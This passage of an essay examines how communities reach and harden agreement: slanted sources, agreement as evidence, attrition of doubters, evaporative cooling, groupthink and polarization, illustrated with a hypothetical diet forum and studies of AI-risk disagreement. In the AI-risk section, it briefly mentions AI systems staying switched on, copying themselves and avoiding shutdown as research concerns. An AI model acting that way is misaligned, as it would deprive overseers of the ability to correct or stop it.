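If the slanted outlets are extreme, with a bias of 0.9, readers on both sides who follow a single outlet choose the neutral one and agree completely. If they read all three, each judges the mixture by her own reasoning and finds that the neutral report plus a little of her own side's slant fits best, so their beliefs correlate at only 0.6. If the slanted outlets are milder, with a bias of 0.7, readers who follow a single outlet pick the one on their own side, and their beliefs are almost uncorrelated. Reading all three raises the correlation to 0.6. Wider reading therefore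 helps people who would otherwise have chosen a slanted source, but it can harm those who would have chosen a neutral one.

Having more sources to choose from can also make things worse. In the model, a single outlet that serves two equally large camps does best by being neutral, but when many outlets compete, some adopt exactly the slant each camp trusts most. Intellectual communities compete for members too, though most aren't businesses. Someone who can choose among hundreds of communities is more likely to find one that shares her particular errors.

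People still need to judge sources by their own reasoning. Gentzkow and colleagues show that someone with no trusted standard could never rule out that a given source was perfectly accurate, or that it was always wrong. In the paper's model, readers go wrong because they are certain that they are unbiased. Admitting to a bias doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since the main results still hold for readers who are certain that they have a particular small bias but are wrong about its size.

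### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement is often a sensible guide to competence. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explain that this is so when two people judge independently and both do better than chance. On yes-or-no questions, if one is right with probability a and the other with probability b,

rate of agreement = (a × b) + (1 − a) × (1 − b).

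Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 80% of the time on 62% of questions, and with an adviser who is right 60% of the time on 54%. Over 100 questions, there is about an 87% chance that the better adviser will agree with her more often. But if she is right only 55% of the time, the agreement rates fall to 53% and 51%, and she would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of ranking the advisers correctly.

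The nurse can do better by giving more weight to agreement on questions where she is confident. If she sees blood sugar readings on every shift, she can judge the forum better by what it says about those than by what it says about ageing. Pescetelli and Yeung note that people can discover that an adviser is better than they are if they weight agreements by confidence, but never if they merely count them. This works only if the nurse is more accurate when she feels more confident.

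All of this depends on independence, which voluntary communities tend to lack because their members often read the same things and started with similar assumptions. Pescetelli and Yeung tested what happens without it. They briefly showed 46 people two boxes of dots and asked which box had more. Participants then heard a virtual adviser's opinion and could change their answer. One adviser was right only 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time, because she tended to make the same mistakes. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed only 60% of the time. This second adviser was especially useful because she disagreed on five out of six questions the participant had got wrong.

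Half of the participants received no feedback on their answers. They reported more trust in advisers who agreed with them, and their reported trust showed no effect of the advisers' accuracy, although accuracy did somewhat affect how they revised their answers. The other half heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. Accuracy affected their trust most, but they still trusted advisers who agreed with them more than equally accurate ones who didn't. That is more circular than the models predict, since the feedback had given them a better way to judge advisers.

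### What people use besides agreement

Both models leave out credentials, which people also use to judge who is informed. In *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*, Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) found that when participants didn't know an expert's views, they put most weight on how long the expert had studied the subject, whether the expert's degree was relevant, and whether other scientists recognised the expert's work.

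Once people knew what an expert thought, agreement affected their trust more than the expert's qualifications did. In one experiment, 1,776 people read about a researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. For some, the researcher had a medical degree and long experience, and for others, a mechanical engineering degree and less experience. The average trust rating was 5.05 for the engineer who shared the participant's view and 4.01 for the doctor who didn't. Shared views had more than twice as large an effect as qualifications, although people in an earlier study had not rated an expert's politics as very relevant.

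This only partly fits the models. Participants thought a researcher who agreed with them had studied the subject for longer and had a more relevant degree, as one would expect if they took agreement as a sign of knowledge. But these effects were much smaller than the effect on trust, so people probably trusted like-minded researchers for other reasons too. Abortion is also a moral question, and it may be reasonable to want advice on it from someone with similar values. That reason would matter less for a factual question, such as how much weight people lose on a diet.

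In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) used a task unrelated to values. Participants guessed which coloured shapes were "blaps", a made-up category, and also answered political questions. They saw the answers of four supposed earlier participants, which were really computer programs. Two of the programs agreed with the participant on 80% of the political questions and two on 20%. In each pair, one program was right on 80% of the shapes and the other on 50%, which is no better than chance. After every guess, participants saw whether the program had been right.

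The 97 people who had correctly identified which programs shared their politics then rated each program's skill at shapes from 0 to 100. They gave 69 to the like-minded program that did no better than chance, and 63 to the accurate program that disagreed with them about politics. They also consulted the like-minded one more often, 30% of the time against 24%, even though they had been promised a bonus for good performance. Accuracy still mattered, since the program they consulted most was both like-minded and accurate.

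Neither model predicts this. The participants had just watched the programs succeed or fail at the task itself, so they had less need to infer skill from political views, even if people who are right about politics are likely to be good at other things too. Marks and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which thinking well of someone in one respect leads people to think well of them in other respects. If so, communities whose members also like one another may overrate themselves by more than the models imply.

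### Where outcomes break the circle

The circle weakens when people can see who turned out to be right. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) had 123 people follow imaginary news stations, each with a panel of five experts who endorsed either a blue policy or a green one. After each of 28 rounds with a station, participants saw which policy was better. They learned to follow a helpful station, to give less weight to one whose experts answered at random, and to believe the opposite of what a lying station told them.

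Participants had more trouble with a slanted station. Its experts endorsed blue 90% of the time when blue was better, but endorsed green only 50% of the time when green was better. They were right 70% of the time overall, not much less than the helpful station's 75%, so the slant was easy to miss. On average, participants partly allowed for it, but many seem not to have noticed it.

In a second experiment, 111 people never learned which policy was better. Instead, they saw the opinions of an independent panel whose members were each right 75% of the time. On average, the participants made no measurable allowance for the slant, although an ideal reasoner would have done nearly as well with the panel's opinions as with full feedback. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* describes a similar weakness. People who couldn't see true outcomes learned more from credible sources than from others,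 but in one experiment they also learned from sources they should have ignored.

Even with good feedback, people still prefer those who agree with them, as the experiments with dots and shapes show, but the feedback lets them also judge others by their accuracy. *Too humble for words* argues that expertise develops best in subjects where events clearly and quickly show which predictions were wrong. Forecasting tournaments could identify good forecasters for the same reason.

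The diet forum discusses some questions that can be answered much sooner than others. A trial can show within a year whether people on a diet lose 8 kg or 2 kg, but it may be decades before anyone knows whether fasting slows human ageing. Until then, members who discuss it will have little to judge one another by except whether they agree.

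## How a group loses the people it fails to convince

People on the diet forum who find the case for fasting unconvincing mostly stop reading about it. That is sensible, but it leaves the discussion mostly to people who find the case convincing. Before long, a regular can truthfully tell the nurse that almost everyone who has studied the arguments in depth accepts them. In his essay *But Have They Engaged With the Arguments?*, the economist Philip Trammell explains why this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

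### Five rounds of argument

Trammell imagines people who hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. Each person perceives the arguments' true strength plus a random error. Those who find the arguments too weak drop out. The others raise their remaining objections, hear a second round of arguments in reply, and decide again whether to go on.

Suppose 1,000 people hear that fasting slows ageing. The case has five steps, and each step convinces 80% of the people who hear it.

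| Step | People who hear it | People who leave unconvinced | Share of hearers who end up as believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 33% |
| 2 | 800 | 160 | 41% |
| 3 | 640 | 128 | 51% |
| 4 | 512 | 102 | 64% |
| 5 | 410 | 82 | 80% |

All 328 people who remain at the end believe the claim. The last column rises steadily, so people who know more of the case are more likely to accept it, but only because the people who weren't convinced have left.

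If the claim needs all five steps to be true, one correct objection is enough to make the claim false. If each step independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%, which leaves a 67% chance that at least one group of leavers was right. The believers still have a good answer to each critic, because four out of five people who heard the rejected step found it convincing, and the critics disagree about what is wrong.

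The same thing happens whether or not the claim is true. Suppose each step would convince 85% of hearers if fasting worked and 80% if it didn't. The forum would end up with 444 believers in the first case and 328 in the second, and they would be unanimous in both. A newcomer who sees only the unanimity can't tell from it whether fasting works. The number of people who dropped out would help, but few communities record it.

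A weak or off-putting early step can make the later ones look stronger. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 newcomers know how to read a clinical trial, and the second step relies on a trial with a flaw that 90% of them would spot. If 80 of them get through the forum's introductory essay, the forum will receive 72 informed objections to the trial. If the essay sneers at doctors so much that only 20 of them finish it, the forum will receive 18. This can happen without anyone planning it, though some email fraudsters may exploit the same effect by opening with an implausible story, which gets rid of recipients who would have caught on later. An abrasive founder can also drive critics away, and followers may then notice that nobody refutes the founder.

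### The believers' reply

Believers can reply that experts usually do know more about their subject. Nearly all evolutionary biologists accept evolution, and people who reject it in the first lecture seldom finish the degree, yet the biologists are still right. Someone who leaves after the second step of an argument may also have an objection that the fourth step answers. Trammell's conclusion depends on the assumption that later arguments would win back few of the people who rejected earlier ones, which is sometimes false.

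So both sides expect knowledge and belief to go together, and finding that they do can't show which side is right. A better test would be to choose people at random and pay them to hear the whole case, including those who would have walked away. In the example, about 33% of them would accept every step if the later arguments won back nobody who had rejected an earlier one. If the later arguments did answer the early objections, the figure might be 60%. With 50 people, that would mean about 30 believers instead of 16, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

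The experiment could therefore be small, but it would take a lot of each person's time. The closest attempts were about the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction, a central worry among rationalists and effective altruists. None used a random sample of the public, but one paid sceptics to hear the arguments at length.

### Eighty hours with the other side

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had not really encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them.

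The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023, as described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants.

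The sceptics were asked to read essays making the case for concern, and most attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Hardly anyone changed their estimate much. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of its members lowered their estimates, but three of them gave the political response to AI as their reason. OpenAI had just released its GPT-4 model, and governments were starting to take the risk more seriously.

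Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side said for itself. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating its force. But the sceptics do seem to have engaged with the other side's arguments.

The project is weaker evidence of what a random person would conclude. The institute picked the sceptics because they had already rejected the claim, so they were harder to persuade than most people under either explanation of why informed people believe it. The result also doesn't show which side is right.

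The reasons for the disagreement do fit Trammell's account. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future, and wanted to see AI systems actually do something dangerous. If a community relied on long arguments, people with the sceptics' attitude would probably leave early, and those who stayed would be unusually comfortable with such arguments.

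The sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while some concerned participants replied that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Which side needs the longer chain of assumptions depends on what one expects by default. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

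Participants also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That may be reasonable, but a group that has lost its doubters will have fewer members who are likely to change their minds.

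### Do people believe more as they learn more?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for a link between knowledge and concern in a larger group. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine learning papers. The 111 who replied rated their familiarity with several AI safety ideas and their agreement with statements about AI risk.

Many respondents knew little about the field's ideas. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, well or fairly well. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). The pattern was similar for "scalable oversight", meaning methods of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of those who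 knew that term, 15% agreed that we can always just turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. But Trammell's filter would also produce these correlations, because researchers who found the first arguments weak would have had little reason to learn its vocabulary. About 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, who knew the terms and were far more worried than the rest. Many of them probably went into safety research because they were worried, so they may partly account for the correlations.

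The survey also included an experiment in which Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the effects of the four texts did not differ significantly. Random assignment suits this question, but a five-minute excerpt is one round of argument at most. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

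A more recent study found that people did change their minds, at least briefly. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. They asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

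| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers changed their estimates the most, as one would expect if the others had heard most of the material before. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their estimates, too few to show a trend. Everyone answered right after the event, when some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

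Before Soares spoke, the audience's average estimate was already 50.5%, and the event raised it to 56.9%. AI researchers who were asked a similar question in 2023 gave an average answer of 16.2%. The two groups' answers are not strictly comparable, because the 2023 question didn't ask people to assume unimpeded development and AI had advanced a great deal by 2026. Still, who chose to attend probably explains much of the 34-point gap between the researchers' answer and the audience's initial estimate, which is far larger than the 6 points the event added. Within the audience, people who knew more about the arguments did not start out significantly more worried. Perhaps the event drew few people who had heard the arguments and rejected them, and few who had never been interested.

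### When the moderates leave

Communities also lose people after a failure such as a wrong prediction or a scandal, and in some groups the members who remain seem more committed than before. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with the facts or with one's own actions. People who have given up a job or their savings for a belief find it painful to admit they were wrong, so they look for reasons to believe even more strongly.

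Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, proposed another explanation, which does not require anyone to become more fanatical. Physicists can cool a cloud of trapped atoms by letting the fastest ones escape. These carry away more than their share of the energy, so the average energy of the rest falls. Similarly, the members who leave a group after a failure may be the ones who already had doubts. The average member is then more committed than before, even if nobody's views have changed.

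If a fraction f of the members leave,

change in the group's average = f ÷ (1 − f) × (average before − average among the leavers).

The diet forum's average estimate of weight loss was 7.4 kg, with ninety members at 8 kg and the ten careful readers at 2 kg. Suppose a large new trial finds a loss of 2 kg, the regulars dismiss it, and the ten careful readers quit in response. The average rises by (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × 5.4 = 0.6 kg, to 8 kg. Now suppose the ten still quit, but the trial persuades the other ninety to lower their estimates to 7.5 kg. The forum's average still rises slightly, from 7.4 kg to 7.5 kg. An outsider who polled the forum before and after would conclude that the trial had made its members more stubborn, even though every remaining member had moved closer to the trial's result.

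By the same formula, a group becomes more moderate if its most devoted members feel the most betrayed and leave first. The arithmetic is certain, but whether groups actually harden depends on who leaves and whether enough people stay for the group to survive.

### The flying saucer that didn't come

Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. Martin predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. According to the book, when neither happened, the committed believers kept their faith and began seeking converts as they never had before. Yudkowsky asked whether the member who walked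 out as soon as the saucer failed to land was more likely to be an average member or a relatively sceptical one.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's main claims are false. Martin and her followers had been seeking converts for months before the flood was due, through magazine articles, letters to editors and talks with visitors. The group broke up soon after that date. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Her later followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy.

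The researchers also interfered far more than they admitted. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and left the house. He later returned and said his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message that the group's goodness had called off the flood only after that. So even the belief that lasted a few days after the failure was partly due to a psychologist who was there to observe it.

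Readers can dispute what Kelly counts as giving up a belief. Charles Laughead, one of Martin's two most important followers, said afterwards that perhaps it was their spirits that had been lifted. Kelly treats this as backtracking, but it could equally be a reinterpretation meant to rescue the prophecy. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian formally recanted, and both kept working with Martin and believing in messages from space. Kelly replies that such beliefs were common among UFO enthusiasts and that the Laugheads held similar ones before they met Martin, so only belief in this particular prophecy should count. Some readers have also objected to Kelly's charge that the psychologists knew their conclusions were false, because evidence that they interfered does not show that they knew this.

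Scholars of religion have cited other cases besides Martin's group as evidence that groups usually survive failed prophecies. Kelly disputes this in a companion article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025). A central problem is survivorship bias, since groups that last are easier to find and study. Suppose 100 groups suffer a failed prophecy and only 10 survive. If scholars find eight of the survivors and two of the groups that collapsed, they will think that 80% survive when the true figure is 10%. Kelly also checked the cases in an influential 1985 review by J. Gordon Melton. Of five supposed survivors, two had fallen apart immediately, one had lost many of its members, and the fate of another was impossible to verify.

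Melton argued that such groups survive because most of them are not built around a single prediction. Members also have rituals, friendships and a wider set of beliefs, so they can reinterpret a failure without losing their reason to belong. That could explain why the Jehovah's Witnesses survived 1975, when many of them expected Armageddon. But Kelly cites research that found failed predictions made the Witnesses less active in seeking converts, so they are a poor example of a group that came back stronger.

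Evaporative cooling has less support than it seemed to have in 2007. *When Prophecy Fails* describes several lightly committed people drifting away early, as the idea predicts. Of 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, the book counted only eight as heavily committed. But the idea also predicts that a hardened core will remain, and at most three people from Martin's group still worked together afterward. In another case that Kelly cites, a Baha'i group whose predicted apocalypse did not happen lost conviction and enthusiasm as well as members.

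Yudkowsky's other examples are anecdotes. After Ayn Rand's followers learned of her affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden, many left with him, and those who stayed with her reportedly became more fanatical. On a mailing list that Yudkowsky used to read, a few left-wing members insulted the libertarians until most of them quit or fell silent, and the discussion moved to the left. The mailing list is the more convincing example, because the departures alone would have moved the discussion. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after a failure, including those who left.

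*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* advises communities to be slow to expel dissenters, because once the most extreme critic leaves, the next most critical member becomes the oddball. But Yudkowsky also thinks a technical forum has to turn some people away to get any work done, and cites Thomas Kuhn's view that a science makes real progress only after it stops trying to be accessible to outsiders. If the diet forum reargued its first step with every newcomer, it would rarely reach the fifth. It could still ask people who leave which step they rejected, and publish the answers where the nurse could read them.

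## How membership changes minds: groupthink and group polarization

Of the 20 doubters who stayed on the diet forum for a year, 12 came to believe that fasting slows ageing. The regulars may have persuaded them, but people who stay that long probably had something in common with the regulars from the start, and that might have led them to the same belief anyway.

### Why influence is hard to see

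*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with a question that parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might say yes because Joey inspires him. Or the two might have become friends through a love of roller coasters, which comes from a taste for thrills that also makes them both want to jump. Holding Joey back will help to keep Ian on the bridge if Joey inspires him, but not if they merely share a taste for thrills.

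Shalizi and Thomas prove that if some unmeasured trait affects both friendship and behaviour, records of who is friends with whom, and of what each person did and when, are not in general enough to separate influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends. What a friend did last year is evidence of the friend's hidden trait. Because friends tend to be alike, it is also evidence of one's own trait, so it helps to predict what one will do next even if friends have no effect on each other.

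Suppose that half of a group of 1,000 people distrust doctors. At the start of the year, 80% of that half believe that fasting slows ageing, as do 20% of the other half. Nobody ever discusses it. During the year, 30% of the doubters who distrust doctors and 5% of the other doubters come to believe it through their own reading. Everyone has one close friend, and in 90% of cases the two share the same attitude to doctors.

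| Doubters at the start of the year | Friend believes | Friend doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust doctors | 74 | 26 |
| Trust doctors | 104 | 296 |
| Came to believe during the year | 27 (15%) | 23 (7%) |

Doubters with a believing friend were twice as likely as other doubters to change their minds, although no friend influenced anyone. The gap would disappear if a researcher had measured distrust and compared distrustful people only with one another. But researchers rarely know that they have measured everything relevant. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of how an online service spread among users of an instant messaging network. The study matched people on 46 characteristics, but it could still have missed a trait that affected both their friendships and their interest in the service.

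Researchers can overestimate selection as well as influence. If programmers mostly befriend programmers, and a popular one takes up fasting, the habit may spread among them until it looks as though something about programmers attracts them to fasting.

Observational studies of political views have produced conflicting results. *Neither influence nor selection* (Wang, Lizardo and Hachen, 2020) followed 679 students in two cohorts at the University of Notre Dame, using their call and text records to see who was in touch with whom. Neither influence nor selection seemed to explain how the students' political orientation changed over four semesters. An earlier study of the same question had found influence but little selection. Both results rest on the assumption that the researchers measured the traits that mattered.

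### What roommates do to each other

Researchers can avoid this problem when someone else decides who spends time with whom, as many American universities do when they assign first-year students to shared rooms. The political scientist Logan Strother and colleagues surveyed 1,641 students at two universities in August 2009, before they moved in, and again the following spring. The universities considered a few preferences, such as smoking and location on campus, but students didn't choose their roommates for their politics.

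Ellwood (2021), in *College students’ political views shift closer to their roommates’ views over time*, reports that 24% of the students changed their answer when asked a second time to place themselves on a five-point scale from far left to far right. A roommate's politics in August helped predict a student's politics in spring, even after the researchers accounted for the student's own initial politics.

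College roommates had a modest effect on each other's politics. According to Times Higher Education's *US students come round to room-mates’ political views* (2020), more than three quarters of students whose roommate had different politics gave the same answer both times they were asked about their own. Of those who changed, more than three quarters moved towards the roommate. So of every 100 students, roughly 18 moved towards the roommate and 6 moved away. Some of the 18 would probably have moved that way anyway, because a student on the far left can only move right, and any roommate who disagrees with her is to her right. On the other hand, a five-point scale misses small changes. TheScienceBreaker's *College roommates influence each other’s political ideology* adds that most students who changed became more moderate.

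Roommates may affect what people do more than what they think. *Parents, Peers and Political Participation* (Gomez and Pietryka, 2025) found that roommates' influence on whether students voted was about as strong as the link between students' turnout and their parents' turnout.

Influence can also work through selection. Sciences Po, a university in Paris that has trained many leading French politicians, puts new students into more or less arbitrary groups for a short time before their courses begin. *Friendship Networks and Political Opinions* reports that members of the same group were more likely to become friends and ended up with more similar opinions. The effect on opinions seems to have occurred mainly among friends whose politics were already similar. They joined political associations together, which kept them alike, while friends who started far apart did not converge.

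### Janis's theory of groupthink

Groupthink is the best-known theory of how a close-knit group can lead its members astray. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes the four American disasters from which Irving Janis developed the theory: the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the decision to cross into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba under President Kennedy, and the escalation of the Vietnam War from 1964 to 1967. Janis compared these with two successes, the Marshall Plan to rebuild Europe after the Second World War and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. He later added the Watergate cover-up as another case of groupthink.

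According to *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022), Janis thought that groupthink required both a cohesive group and faults in how the group worked, such as isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushed a favourite option, no orderly method for making decisions, or members with similar backgrounds and ideologies. He thought stress added to the risk, especially when members saw little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

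Janis expected these conditions to produce eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and stereotype their opponents. They pressure dissenters and keep their own doubts quiet, so everyone seems to agree. Some act as "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information, as a forum moderator might by deleting links to unfavourable trials. The group then considers few options, overlooks the risks of the one it prefers, seldom consults experts and has no plan in case things go wrong.

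Janis said a group suffered from groupthink only if it showed nearly all of these symptoms, along with the causes and the poor decision-making. He also had in mind urgent, high-stakes decisions. By that standard, a diet forum whose members spend years discussing fasting could hardly suffer from groupthink, however much they agree.

### How much of the theory survives

Janis chose his cases knowing how they had turned out. If most presidents rely on close-knit, isolated groups of advisers, such groups will be behind most successes as well as most disasters.

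McCauley's 1989 reanalysis checked each case for eight possible causes of groupthink. All eight were present in Watergate, but only three at Pearl Harbor, fewer than the four in the Marshall Plan. McCauley also divided the Cuban missile crisis into two decisions. Kennedy's advisers quickly agreed on a tough military response, which McCauley classed as groupthink. They then carefully considered what form it should take and chose a naval blockade, Janis's model of a good decision. Six of the causes were present for the hasty decision and five for the careful one.

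The theory's terms are also loose enough to fit cases that seem to contradict it. Another researcher, Raven, found that the 12 people around President Nixon during Watergate were not very close. Janis replied that the real decision-makers were a core group of five, who were close.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues published the most thorough historical study of groupthink in 1992. They used books and articles about ten decisions to rate each one on a standard set of descriptions. They agreed with Janis about which of his seven cases involved groupthink. They found that groupthink was linked to faults in how an organisation worked, but not to cohesion or stressful circumstances. However, the books and articles were written after the outcomes were known, which may have coloured their accounts.

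Experiments avoid this problem because researchers set up the groups before anyone knows how well they will do. The 11 laboratory studies that Esser reviewed gave little support to Janis's claim about cohesion. A meta-analysis of nine experiments found no overall link between how cohesive groups were and how well they decided. It did find tentative evidence that cohesion could do harm in large groups whose members were held together by liking one another rather than by commitment to the task, which may be true of some online communities.

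Directive leadership has better support as a cause of groupthink. Groups whose leaders pushed their own solutions usually mentioned fewer facts and considered fewer options. In an experiment by Leana, groups tended to go along with a leader who stated a preference early, although members agreed with it less in private. Another experiment found that people censored themselves more under directive leaders. Contrary to Janis's prediction, however, three studies found less self-censorship in cohesive groups, perhaps because people feel safer disagreeing with friends.

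Few experiments have produced the bad decisions that groupthink theory is meant to explain. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, note that studies of cohesion and leadership style found no harm to performance, and that researchers have rarely found the full pattern Janis described. One of their own experiments came closer. Cohesive groups made poor decisions after hearing that a video of them would be used in training classes if they did badly, but they did better when they had an excuse for failing.

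A later test of the whole theory was more damaging. According to Aldag, Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions in 2000 and found clear support for two, but significant effects in the opposite direction for seven others. If the theory had been irrelevant, about one of the 23 results should have looked significant by chance, so the seven are hard to dismiss.

Reviewers have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. In 1993, Aldag and Sally Fuller proposed replacing groupthink with a more general model of group decisions, and Aldag now thinks the idea of groupthink survives because it makes a good story. Esser thought the theory had led to useful research. Turner and Pratkanis said the evidence best fits a looser version of the theory, in which the effects depend on which causes occur together. That version may be true, but almost any result would fit it.

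Many people use "groupthink" to mean that a group agrees too readily. Aldag accepts this usage, but points out that psychologists knew about the problem long before Janis. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines was the same length as another, after hearing a group of actors give the same wrong answer. Glaeser and Sunstein (2007), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, report that about 70% of participants went along with the actors at least once in 12 questions. In a similar experiment on political opinions, 19% of people asked alone agreed that a society could suspend free speech when it felt threatened, compared with 58% of those who first heard four others agree.

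The nurse therefore has little reason to worry just because the forum's regulars are close friends, but more if its founder announces a conclusion before anyone else has spoken.

### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

Conformity doesn't necessarily make a group more extreme. If the diet forum's ninety members who say 8 kg and the ten who say 2 kg all moved halfway towards their average of 7.4 kg, they would say 7.7 kg and 4.7 kg, but the average would still be 7.4 kg. In group polarization, the average itself moves further in the direction the group already leaned.

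Psychologists first noticed group polarization in the early 1960s, when people who were inclined to take risks became more inclined to do so after discussing them. They called it the "risky shift", but the name was too narrow, because Taiwanese participants became more cautious after discussing many of the same choices. Groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, whether towards risk or caution. In a later experiment in Colorado, people from liberal Boulder moved left on climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions after talking to one another, while people from conservative Colorado Springs moved right.

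Part of the explanation may be that members of a like-minded group hear mostly one side's arguments. Suppose each of five forum members knows two arguments for fasting that the others haven't heard, and all five know the same argument against it. Once they have shared these, each knows ten arguments for fasting and one against, even if a wider debate would have produced ten on each side.

Social comparison may also play a part. People who think of themselves as a little bolder than average, or a little more critical of the government, may join a group and find that everyone else is just as bold or critical. To keep seeing themselves that way, they have to take more extreme positions.

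Glaeser and Sunstein point out that perfectly rational people would polarize too. Suppose three forum members expect a new diet to have no effect on weight, give or take half a kilogram. Each then reads a different small trial, and such trials are typically off by about 1 kg. The three trials find losses of 0, 1 and 2 kg. Under Bayes' rule, someone who has read n independent trials should believe

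estimated loss = average result × n ÷ (n + 4).

Alone, the three members should therefore estimate losses of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 kg. After sharing their evidence, they should all estimate 0.43 kg, which is more extreme than any of their earlier estimates because each member now has more evidence.

But suppose all three had read the same trial, which found a loss of 1 kg. Discussing it would tell them nothing new, and they should still estimate a loss of 0.2 kg. If they mistook one another's reports for separate trials, they would again estimate 0.43 kg. A hundred members who made the same mistake would estimate 0.96 kg. Their typical error would be about 1 kg, compared with 0.45 kg for someone who had read the trial on their own, but they would think it was only about 0.1 kg.

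Glaeser and Sunstein call people who make this mistake "Credulous Bayesians". They update correctly on what they think is new information, but fail to notice how much of it comes from a common source. As evidence, Glaeser and Sunstein note that groups polarize even when members hear one another's conclusions without the reasons. But conclusions can carry real information, as they did when the three members had read different trials, so this evidence isn't decisive. Glaeser and Sunstein argue more persuasively that the people in Colorado had little to teach one another about such familiar issues, though this depends on a guess about what the participants already knew. Forum members who all read the same popular posts seem especially likely to make this mistake.

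### Experiments that disagree

Three studies give very different impressions of what discussion does to a group: *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers* (Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley, 2023), *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues), and *Deliberation in Group Decisions* (Jachimowicz and Puppe, 2025).

| | Hobolt and colleagues | Luskin and colleagues | Jachimowicz and Puppe |
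|---|---|---|---|
| People | 724 Labour and Conservative supporters in England | 5,736 people in 21 events, mostly in the US and Britain | 216 people in Germany, mostly students |
| Groups | 6 to 8 people, like-minded or mixed | Small groups formed at random | 3 people, like-minded or mixed |
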